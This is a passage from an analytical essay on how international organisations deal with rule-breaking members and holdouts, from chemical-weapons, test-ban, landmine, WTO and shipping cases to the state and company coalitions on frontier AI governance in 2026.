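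The 2021 decision required the OPCW's director-general to report that Syria had completed every step demanded of it. In November 2025 the Conference relaxed this requirement and let the Council decide, "taking into account any progress made". OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) states that this sets no precedent. The change rewarded a government that was willing to disarm, but the next suspended state will probably ask for the same flexibility.

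L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the suspension "largely symbolic". But the convention forbids expelling a member, so Syria still had to declare and destroy its weapons during the suspension. The new government inherited these duties and did not have to negotiate to rejoin.

### Mercosur: removing a member to get round its veto

Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, has suspended two members, and in one case the suspension let the others bypass a holdout. Venezuela could join only if every member's parliament approved, and Paraguay's senate refused. In June 2012 that senate removed Paraguay's president after a trial of about a day. Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay suspended Paraguay for breaching the bloc's democracy clause, and admitted Venezuela a month later. Paraguay's new government could reasonably suspect that the others had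 brought the charge in order to admit Venezuela.

In December 2016 Mercosur's four founding members, including Paraguay, whose own suspension had ended, suspended Venezuela because it had not written the bloc's rules on trade and human rights into its own law. They added a suspension under the democracy clause in August 2017. Venezuela's foreign minister called the first suspension a coup attempt and refused to recognise it. Nicolás Maduro stayed in power for nine years after the first suspension.

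### What if a treaty has no clause?

Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if a state commits a material breach, meaning it violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, the other parties can unanimously agree to suspend or end the treaty, either for that state or for everyone. Mańko (2023), in *Suspension and expulsion of states from international organisations*, notes that some experts think this could justify expelling a member from an organisation. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that organisations do suspend members even when their charters have no suspension clause, which gives this view some support, at least for suspension.

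Two other parts of Article 60 let states act without unanimity. A state specially affected by a breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the state at fault. If a breach by one party radically changes every party's position, as cheating on a disarmament treaty might, any other party can suspend its own obligations altogether. Suspension protects a state from being the only one to comply, but the violator remains a party and the treaty becomes weaker for those that were complying.

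### Do suspended states reform, return or leave?

The best evidence comes from a dataset that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas compiled from news archives, organisations' records and secondary sources. It covers 198 states and 534 formal organisations, each with a founding treaty, a secretariat and at least three members. *Exiting an international organization*, their article in Good Authority, reports 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022 and 101 suspensions, including a handful of permanent expulsions, between 1939 and 2022. Almost 70% of the suspensions followed coups, rigged elections or sharp losses of democracy and human rights, so the data are more useful for understanding how organisations punish juntas than how they punish states that break arms or trade rules.

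Almost 80% of suspended states eventually returned to the same organisation, compared with half of those that withdrew. But a state's return is poor evidence that it has reformed. The Arab League suspended Syria in 2011 and readmitted it in 2023 with Assad still in power, the same year the OPCW tightened its measures against his government.

The 2024 paper, a conference draft with provisional figures, tests the effects directly. A coup frightens investors whether or not the country is suspended, so Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas compare each country with itself over time and control for coups, other losses of democracy and wars. They also run models that first predict which countries will commit a violation.

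- **Reputation.** Suspension goes with a fall of 2.7 points in a country's political risk score, on a scale of 100. The effect is concentrated in poorer countries and in regimes between democracy and autocracy. Richer countries showed no measurable loss.
- **Further sanctions.** Suspended states were more likely to face sanctions from the UN Security Council and other bodies afterwards. In 2013, for example, the African Union suspended the Central African Republic before the Council acted.
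- **Reform.** Suspension had no measurable effect on the level of democracy, the time to the next election or civil war. Human rights were worse during suspensions, probably because the original crisis was still unfolding.

The reform test is the weakest of the three, because it compares suspended states with other countries that differ from them in many ways. None of the tests can measure how many governments followed the rules because they feared suspension. Even so, the result matches the individual cases. Greece left the Council of Europe in 1969 to avoid suspension and rejoined in 1974 after its military regime fell. Yugoslavia returned to the OSCE after Slobodan Milošević lost power, and Syria regained its vote after Assad fell. In all three cases, the government that broke the rules never reformed, and its successor brought the country back.

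Some suspended states later withdraw. West Africa's regional bloc, ECOWAS, suspended Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger after coups, and the three withdrew in January 2025 and formed their own alliance. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) describes this as an effort to save face. But governments carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave. The same brief finds that withdrawals seldom destroy an organisation, though the risk rises when a founding member leaves.

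Powerful states mostly avoid suspension and expulsion. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that organisations are significantly less likely to suspend a country that has oil, a large economy or an alliance with a regional power. Russia's removal from the Council of Europe is therefore unusual, and it happened only after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### Is it better to keep a rule-breaker inside?

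The case for keeping a rule-breaker inside is strongest if its duties end with its membership. Expelling Iran from the NPT, for example, would give up the legal claim that inspectors are trying to enforce. Meetings also give members information and a channel for bargaining that they would otherwise need to rebuild. Expulsion can also be a relief to the expelled government. Since its expulsion from the Council of Europe, Russia no longer has to answer new cases at the European Court of Human Rights, and what it lost was mainly standing.

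Coalitions have reason to remove a member because it can do damage from its seat, through vetoes or leaks, and because if a breach goes unpunished, other members learn that the rule is optional. But exclusion deters only if members would miss what they lose. Mercosur can withdraw trade rights, but the Council of Europe had little that Russia's government still wanted.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different members in mind. Losing its vote would stop a spoiler but not a leak, because a state in Syria's position can still attend the Conference and listen. To prevent leaks, a suspected proxy has to lose its seat or its access to papers. A defector that has hidden weapons is more dangerous if inspectors lose their right to enter, so the OPCW's approach of removing a member's vote while keeping its duties in force suits it best.

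The weakness of that combination is that a suspended state can stop cooperating, as Yugoslavia did with the monitors in Kosovo. It works best if the state wants its rights back, or if the others can monitor it without its help. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU considered Russia's place in each organisation separately. Agence Europe reported that in March 2022 the Council's secretariat proposed weighing the EU's interests and the legal options in each case.

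## What happens when willing states move the talks to another forum?

A majority that cannot suspend a blocking state can sometimes finish the work without that state. The majority can take the text to a body that decides by vote, write a separate treaty among the states that want one, or make a deal among some members inside the original organisation. None of these options makes the objector join, so the result depends on how much the others can achieve alone.

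### Taking the text to a vote

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions. States negotiated it from 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus. In August 1996 India refused to accept the final draft. Australia's ambassador, Richard Butler, then took the text to the UN General Assembly, where India had one vote and no veto. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to three, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, a doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons. Bhutan and Libya voted with India.

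India had called for an end to nuclear testing since 1954, and its objections were to the treaty itself. Outlook India reported that India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, complained that the text banned only explosions, so the nuclear powers could go on improving their weapons with computer simulations and laboratory tests. India also wanted a timetable for disarmament. But it was keeping open the option of testing its own nuclear weapons, which it did less than two years later.

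The Arms Trade Treaty followed the same route in 2013. The United States had agreed to take part in the negotiations only if they ran by consensus. On 28 March Iran, North Korea and Syria used that rule to block the final text. Iran and Syria objected that it did not ban arms sales to aggressors or to armed groups fighting a government. North Korea objected that it favoured exporters over importers. All three also faced arms embargoes. Five days later the General Assembly adopted the text by 154 votes to three, with 23 abstentions, and the United States voted in favour.

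In both cases the negotiators had nearly finished, so the Assembly only had to approve a text that most governments already accepted. A vote is less useful to states that have not yet been able to start negotiating. It also binds nobody, because each government still decides whether to sign and ratify. Russia, India and China abstained on the Arms Trade Treaty. China joined in 2020, but Russia and India have stayed out. The United States signed, then announced in 2019 that it would not ratify.

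### How 44 named states got a lasting veto

The General Assembly bypassed India's veto over the test-ban text, but the text itself lets India block the treaty from entering into force. Under Article XIV, the treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 listed states have ratified it, as a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1996). The list, which includes India, consists of members of the Geneva conference that had nuclear power or research reactors.

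Britain, China and Russia wanted the list because they did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. Frontline, an Indian magazine, calls the clause the product of "backroom manoeuvres" against those countries. India objected that other states were trying to impose a duty on it without its consent. Instead, the clause allowed India to keep the ban from taking legal effect for any state.

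Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the test-ban treaty in July 2026, according to *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), a statement by the treaty's organisation, CTBTO. Nine of the 44 states whose ratification the treaty needs to enter into force are still missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. The rule therefore also lets a state withdraw its consent after ratifying, and each missing state can point to the others as a reason to wait.

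Article XIV of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires 44 named states to ratify before the treaty takes effect. Johnson (2009), in *Unfinished Business*, calls this article the treaty's "Achilles heel". If it had required only three-quarters of the 44, the treaty would now be in force, because 35 have ratified. Its parties would be legally bound and subject to on-site inspections, but the states that other governments suspect of secret tests would still be outside the treaty and could not be inspected under it. The strict rule has therefore probably done less harm than the long delay suggests, though a treaty in force would put more pressure on the states outside it.

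The 1967 treaty that bans nuclear weapons in Latin America handled holdouts better than the test-ban treaty has. Both required wide ratification, but the 1967 treaty let each state waive that condition for itself. It took effect among the willing states while Argentina, Brazil and Cuba were still outside, and all three later joined. The test-ban treaty has no such waiver. States that have ratified it can meet to discuss how to speed up the remaining ratifications, but they cannot remove a state from the list of those that must ratify.

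The treaty has still had some effect. Its organisation runs a worldwide network of stations that detect nuclear explosions. Johnson (2013) reports in *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice* that no signatory had tested since signing. None has openly tested since then. India, Pakistan and North Korea, which did test, never signed. But four of the five recognised nuclear powers had already announced pauses in testing by 1992, so the treaty may have confirmed their restraint more than it caused it.

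That restraint is now in doubt. The United States has accused China and Russia of very small secret tests, which both deny, and President Trump has threatened to resume American testing. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) says the administration took no steps toward testing in 2026 but is probably still exploring its options. Inspectors could help settle the accusations, but they have no right to visit any test site until the treaty takes effect. The association recommends voluntary measures instead. One American proposal from 2023 would let the United States, Russia and China observe each other's permitted experiments with radiation detectors.

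### Writing a separate treaty

In May 1996 states agreed to restrict landmines but not to ban them. They were meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus and is now a forum for talks on autonomous weapons. In October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every government that wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines to return to Ottawa and sign one by the end of 1997. The states that accepted negotiated in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for several changes, including an exception for the mines that protect South Korea, and withdrew when the others refused. In December 1997, the treaty was signed by 122 states.

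Supporters of a ban on nuclear weapons followed a similar course two decades later. In 2017 a UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to attend, voted against. The nuclear-armed states stayed away, arguing that deterrence keeps the peace and that the new treaty would undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

| Treaty | Adopted | States needed to bring it into force | In force | Main states that have not ratified |
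|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban | 1996 | 44 named states | No | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea |
| Landmine ban | 1997 | Any 40 | 1999 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, South Korea |
| Arms Trade Treaty | 2013 | Any 50 | 2014 | United States, Russia, India |
| Nuclear-weapon ban | 2017 | Any 50 | 2021 | All nine nuclear-armed states |

### Do these treaties change what outsiders do?

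The landmine ban offers the best evidence that a treaty negotiated in another forum can influence states that don't join it. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, and by 2024 only about a dozen had not given up production. Open trade in the mines has almost stopped, even among states outside the treaty. In 2014 President Obama limited American use of the mines to the Korean peninsula, explicitly to bring the United States closer to a treaty it had not joined.

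But some of this restraint came before the treaty. The United States stopped exporting the mines in 1992, five years before the signing, and last used them on a large scale in the Gulf War of 1991. The public campaign that produced the treaty also influenced outsiders directly, so its effect is hard to separate from the treaty's. Outsiders could also reverse their policies without breaking any promise. Trump dropped Obama's limits in 2020, Biden restored them in 2022, and in 2024 Biden sent the mines to Ukraine, a treaty member.

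Russia never joined the Mine Ban Treaty and has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. In response, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the treaty in 2025 and 2026, saying they could not give up a weapon that a hostile neighbour was free to use. Recorded deaths and injuries from mines and other explosive remnants fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, but passed 6,000 in 2024.

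The evidence that the nuclear-weapon ban has had an effect is weaker. ABP, the large Dutch pension fund, announced in 2018 that it would sell its shares in makers of nuclear weapons. In November 2022 the leaders of the G20 called nuclear threats "inadmissible", five months after the treaty's members had condemned all such threats. But no nuclear-armed state has reduced its arsenal because of the treaty, and China has roughly doubled its arsenal since 2017.

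States that possess a weapon sometimes concede more when talks stay in a forum that includes them. The five nuclear powers entered the test-ban talks hoping to keep the right to some small explosions. They could not agree on which ones, and public anger at French tests in 1995 helped persuade President Clinton to accept a total ban. Johnson attributes this shift to protest outside Geneva and to scientists who showed that a total ban was workable. All five powers then signed the treaty on the first day it was open for signature.

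A separate treaty therefore works best when the outsiders value the weapon so little that criticism can get them to give it up. Large armies could manage without anti-personnel mines, at least until they faced a major land war. Governments that think their survival depends on a weapon have ignored the criticism.

### Making a deal among some members of the WTO

States that want to keep using an organisation's staff, courts and rules can try to agree among themselves inside it. The EU's enhanced cooperation is one example. At the WTO, a plurilateral agreement binds only the members that sign it, but every member has to consent before it can enter the WTO's rulebook, so a state with no duties under the agreement can still block it.

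Support for the agreement on easing foreign investment, which India opposed in 2024, had grown to 131 of the WTO's 166 members, including 94 developing countries, by the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. South Africa and Türkiye withdrew their objections, but India blocked the agreement alone. Karl Sauvant and Rajesh Aggarwal point out in *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation*, a guest article for St. Martin News Network, that India has already made similar reforms at home. India said it objected to the precedent. It argued that adding the agreement risked eroding the WTO's founding principles, and that members should first agree on legal safeguards for all such deals.

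Ministers at the conference also deadlocked on whether to extend a ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, almost the only decision of substance before them, according to Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026).

In September India circulated principles for the safeguards it had in mind. Days earlier, a summit of the BRICS group, which includes India and China, had called for ways to bring plurilateral deals into the WTO. Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) reports that experts disagree over whether India is softening its position or only wants to look more conciliatory. Members would still have to turn the principles into rules, and India could veto those as well.

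After other WTO members blocked an agreement on electronic commerce, 67 of its supporters announced that they would apply it among themselves under interim arrangements. They asked the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, to serve as its depositary, who receives ratifications, and asked the WTO's staff to support it. India and Pakistan objected in July 2026. Pakistan said it had no problem with the agreement's content, only with using the WTO's institutions without the members' consent.

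The United States and Brazil, which normally support such deals, raised similar doubts, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). The American delegation said the e-commerce deal was not a WTO agreement. Okonjo-Iweala answered that international law allowed her to accept the role and WTO rules did not forbid it, but she urged the participants to settle it with the other members. The United States criticised her again in October, and the EU defended her.

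An arrangement for appeals at the WTO has avoided most of this trouble. Since 2020 a group that now has more than 50 WTO members, including the EU, China and Japan, has agreed to send appeals to arbitrators while the United States keeps the Appellate Body empty. The group did not need anyone else's permission because WTO rules already let two members choose arbitration. The arrangement cannot help a member with a complaint against the United States, which has not joined.

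### Will the talks on autonomous weapons move?

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 parties. Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day of the convention's review conference in November 2026. Midway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The week ended with the mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, and Løvold notes that this gives Russia and the United States a veto over any later move to binding rules.

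A chair can sometimes work around a procedural veto. When the Geneva conference failed to agree on an agenda in 1995, its president got the members to continue the test-ban talks as if it had one. But almost every government wanted those talks to continue, whereas in 2026 Russia objected to negotiating at all, so a similar manoeuvre would not have helped.

Løvold concludes that states which want a treaty will have to pursue it in another forum. They have the votes in the General Assembly, where 166 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024 and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The General Assembly could open negotiations under a rule that allows voting, as it did for the nuclear-weapon ban, or a group of governments could invite the others to a separate conference, as Canada did for the landmine ban.

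The resulting treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not include Russia or the United States. It could still set a standard for the many countries that buy these weapons, and discourage companies and banks from dealing in them. But armies are using more autonomy in the war in Ukraine, which makes the weapons look more like nuclear arms than like landmines in 1997. Members that border a hostile non-member might also leave, as several of Russia's neighbours left the landmine ban.

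### The shipping deal: a voting body can stall too

Members of the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, can amend its main treaty on pollution from ships without consensus, by a two-thirds vote of the parties present and voting. An amendment then takes effect unless a third of the parties, or states with half the world's merchant tonnage, object, so silence counts as consent. The test-ban treaty, by contrast, cannot take effect until 44 particular states ratify it, so any one of them can block it by doing nothing.

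In April 2025 members approved the Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. It would have limited emissions from ships' fuel and charged ships that exceeded the limits, with the money going to a fund to help developing countries. The United States called it a global carbon tax that would raise prices for Americans. Before the October vote on final adoption, the United States threatened supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions.

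Saudi Arabia then proposed postponing the decision for a year, which needed only a simple majority. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, and Greece and Cyprus broke with the EU by abstaining. The 49 states that wanted to continue were 46% of those voting for or against, so the framework would probably have missed the two-thirds it needed. Opponents may have pressed harder because the framework could take effect easily once adopted, which made adoption their last good chance to stop it.

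The year's delay did not restore the majority. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the framework came through another round of talks in September 2026 largely intact. By late November, several delegations were arguing that the pollution treaty did not allow compulsory payments. The IMO had reserved 4 December to resume the postponed session, but it gave the day to its regular committee instead (Ship & Bunker, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week*, 2026), and no vote took place.

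Members instead approved an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the outline replaces the framework's two levels of emissions targets with a single one that splits in two at some later date. It would also let shipping companies invest in cleaner projects, and possibly earn a return on them, instead of paying into the fund. Ships would have to comply from 2030 at the earliest.

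The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, saying that forcing a result at the expense of unity could make it harder to write the guidelines and set up the checks that the rules need (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). This is a reasonable concern, because governments have to enforce the rules on ships in their own ports. But Tonga warned that the new text only delays the main arguments until the next session, and Carbon Brief notes that even this version may not win a majority.

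Tuvalu's foreign minister, Simon Kofe, said his country was ready to "bring the fight elsewhere", for example to the International Court of Justice. The EU has had its own rules since 2024, charging ships for emissions on voyages to and from its ports, whatever flag they fly. Shipowners want a global system to replace such charges so that they do not pay twice for the same emissions, which gives part of the industry a reason to press holdout governments.

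## Which states and companies are inside and outside today's AI coalitions?

None of today's frontier AI coalitions makes binding decisions, so a spoiler has little to block. Their problem is holdouts. Neither the United States nor China signed the two main AI safety declarations of autumn 2026, although American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. The United States leads another group, Pax Silica, which works on the supply of chips, minerals and energy. China is not a member, and the members have not agreed to limit any model.

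### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. They acknowledged that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to study the risks together. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish risk thresholds and not to develop any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. China did not sign the governments' statement in Seoul.

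The next two summits moved away from safety. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government thought the text too vague on global governance and too weak on national security. In New Delhi a year later, the United States, China and more than 80 other countries and organisations endorsed a declaration that deals mostly with access to AI and its economic benefits. All its commitments are voluntary.

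The two powers have signed the same agreements only when those agreements required little of them, much as Barrett's model would predict. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a binding treaty, but it protects human rights and democracy and does not restrict the training of powerful models.

### The groupings in December 2026

| Grouping | Members | What they agreed | How it decides | Main absentees |
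|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | 20 countries and the European Commission | To call for mandatory testing, shared incident reports and a possible UN-linked institution | No decisions; other leaders can still sign | United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, India |
| Paris Declaration on AI safety and security (November 2026) | 9 states and 9 companies | Common evaluation methods, shutdown mechanisms, incident alerts | No voting; each signatory carries out its own promises | United States, China, Google, Meta |
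| Pax Silica (December 2025) | About two dozen countries, ten of which signed the San Francisco Declaration | Secure supply chains and protection of sensitive technology | No voting rule in the founding text | China |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation (July 2026) | 38 countries by August | Cooperation that respects each state's "digital sovereignty" | Standing organisation | United States |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2024) | Nine countries, including the United States, and the EU at its founding | Shared methods for testing models | Technical work, no binding decisions | China |
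| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | All UN members | Scientific reports and regular talks | General Assembly, by majority if necessary | None, but the United States opposed the panel |
| US–China dialogue (September 2026) | Two | Talks and a channel for AI incidents | Both must agree | Everyone else |

### The two safety declarations

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts 21 countries. The list remains open, so the count may grow.

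The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release that gives independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

Most of these requests would require little sacrifice from the signatories. None of the 20 countries is home to a leading frontier developer, and only the Netherlands controls one of the main chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The Call is shallow by Downs and colleagues' measure of depth, because it hardly changes what its signatories would have done anyway. Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, wants Europe to secure its own access to computing power, but she told a London audience in *AI and a Case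 for European Confidence* that this "has nothing to do with the race for frontier AI".

The signatories do have a strong interest in what the developers' home states allow. Mid-sized economies can adopt foreign systems and risk losing access to them, or limit adoption and fall behind, according to a memo from Uppsala University (2026). The memo proposes that they pool compute, energy, talent and data to build competitive models of their own. That would give them something to bargain with, but it would also add another developer to the race that many of them want to bring under control. For now, Norway plans to work through its neighbours by making frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

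France, which did not sign the Call at its launch, hosted the Paris meeting on 9 November. The official list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine states (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six states and ten companies the day after the meeting, adding the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

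The Paris text has more substance than the Call because companies signed it. Developers promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training and internal use. They also promised to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves much to the developer's judgement. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers. The signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format so that others can compare them. But they set no deadlines or common risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

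The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign. President Emmanuel Macron therefore obtained promises from three of the most important American companies but not from their government. Congress similarly dealt with Toshiba rather than Japan, although the companies in Paris volunteered.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

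The State Department launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025 with eleven state signatories, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026). In the founding *Pax Silica Declaration*, members agree to reduce "excessive dependencies", coordinate against unfair trade practices and cooperate in protecting sensitive technology. The partnership extends from minerals to frontier models. Members also call trustworthy AI systems essential to security, but the declaration contains no testing requirement or limit on capabilities.

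Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica at a summit in June 2026, bringing its membership to more than 20. At the summit, the United States also issued a Declaration on AI Opportunity, which favours growth over restrictions, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026).

On 15 November ten of the members signed a further declaration in San Francisco. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed that they want to protect technologies whose theft would give a hostile state a military or economic advantage, and infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and data systems. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists five proposed working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply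 chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. The security and resilience group could in principle take up model safety, but the declared purpose is to protect the supply chain from outsiders.

Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out that the declaration creates no treaty obligations or automatic trade bans. In March the State Department announced that it intended to provide $250 million for the group, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no record of how much, if any, Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.

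Two important suppliers, Taiwan and the Netherlands, are missing from the ten. The Netherlands had joined Pax Silica in June, and its government is lobbying against the American MATCH Act.

No country signed all three texts, but five signed both a safety text and the San Francisco Declaration, the American text. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the Call, and Britain and Japan signed the Paris declaration, so a government can belong to both kinds of group.

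### Why does the United States stay out of the safety declarations?

Jacob Helberg, the official in charge of Pax Silica, describes AI as a race. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, he said that the United States must win on innovation, market share and supply chains, and that opponents use dependency "as a leash". He told a congressional committee that the question was "who will control the industrial foundations that make AI possible". New India Abroad, which reported the testimony, also reported that a White House adviser said the United States "totally" rejects global AI governance.

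The leading country would lose the most from a common limit, at least if its lead is worth what Helberg thinks, so refusal is consistent with his view. But the same view also gives the United States a reason to want limits that bind China. The refusal is also incomplete, since the United States helped found the network of government testing bodies in 2024, when its members still called them AI safety institutes.

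The United States has also tried to make its coalition exclusive. In August the State Department prepared a letter asking the 35 signatories of its June statement on AI opportunity to choose between American and Chinese AI frameworks, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026). So far, joining the American side does not guarantee easy access to chips. A rule the US published in October requires a licence to export advanced chips to five countries it treats as likely routes to China, including Singapore, which signed the San Francisco Declaration a month later.

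### What does China object to?

The Chinese foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by calling AI a common asset of humanity and saying that states should not draw ideological lines or form exclusive blocs. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argues that AI depends on open-source developers, factories and markets in many countries, so excluding China would raise costs for everyone. It also cites a Spanish institute's remark from January that Pax Silica has no implementation mechanism. The members have since proposed working groups, but the criticism is still largely fair.

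Chinese officials object to the chip rules on similar grounds. The Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2026* (2026) records the complaint that the October rule is "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction".

China has meanwhile founded its own group, the World AI Cooperation Organisation. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, and nine more had joined by mid-August. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* that President Xi Jinping used the accompanying summit to call for "a symphony of international cooperation" instead of a solo by one country.

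China's case for universal membership has some force, because an agreement on dangerous models that leaves out a leading developer is close to the worst cases described by Barrett and by Maggi and Morelli. But China's doctrine makes a strict agreement harder. In a July position paper, the government argued that states have a right to choose their own path of technological development and should respect each other's digital sovereignty. A government could use these principles to refuse inspectors or a common limit on training. Universal membership on those terms would probably produce another text like New Delhi's.

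### The United Nations and the two powers' own talks

Every state already belongs to the UN, so membership is no obstacle there. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegation argued that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate. The United States could not block the appointment, but neither the panel nor the dialogue can bind it. The Security Council, which discussed AI on 23 September, can issue binding orders, but the United States and China can each veto them.

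The United States and China also agreed after a September summit to open a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. The Chinese account was that AI should stay under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement included that promise.

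The joint text that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen does not mention AI. Its four points concern UN reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risks, according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The US-China channel is still the only small forum that includes both governments whose companies lead in AI. Other states have no seat in it, and either side can end it at will.

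### Can a company be a holdout?

Google and Meta did not sign the Paris declaration, though both had accepted the Seoul commitments in 2024. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* (2025) observed that OpenAI, Meta and Google had all resisted government controls while accepting looser voluntary promises. But in August 2026 leading AI companies signed an appeal for state regulation, according to Knudsen's *KI-gigantene vil trekke i bremsene* (2026). A company can sincerely want a rule for all developers and still refuse to restrain itself alone, for the same reason that the states Barrett describes stay out of a treaty they favour.

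The earlier example of five developers gives a rough estimate of how much a company's refusal matters. If all five follow common rules, the yearly chance of a serious accident falls from 9.6% to 2.5%. If two stay out, it falls to 5.4%, which is still about 60% of the possible reduction. This assumes real common rules, which the Paris signatories have yet to write.

Unlike a state, a company is subject to governments that can compel it. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that sells general-purpose models in the EU. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice in July 2025, citing legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act, but it still had to meet the Act's requirements. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. A company can still avoid the Act by keeping a product off the European market, and a law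 on sales constrains a model less if the company uses it only internally.

A company's home government has the most power over it. In June 2026 the United States ordered that foreign nationals lose access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to the European AI Forum's *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026), a press release from an industry group that wants Europe to build its own models. Such an order could also stop an American company from keeping the promise it made in Paris, because many of the independent evaluators it might let in would be foreign nationals.

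## What leverage would a compute agreement have over non-members and cheats?

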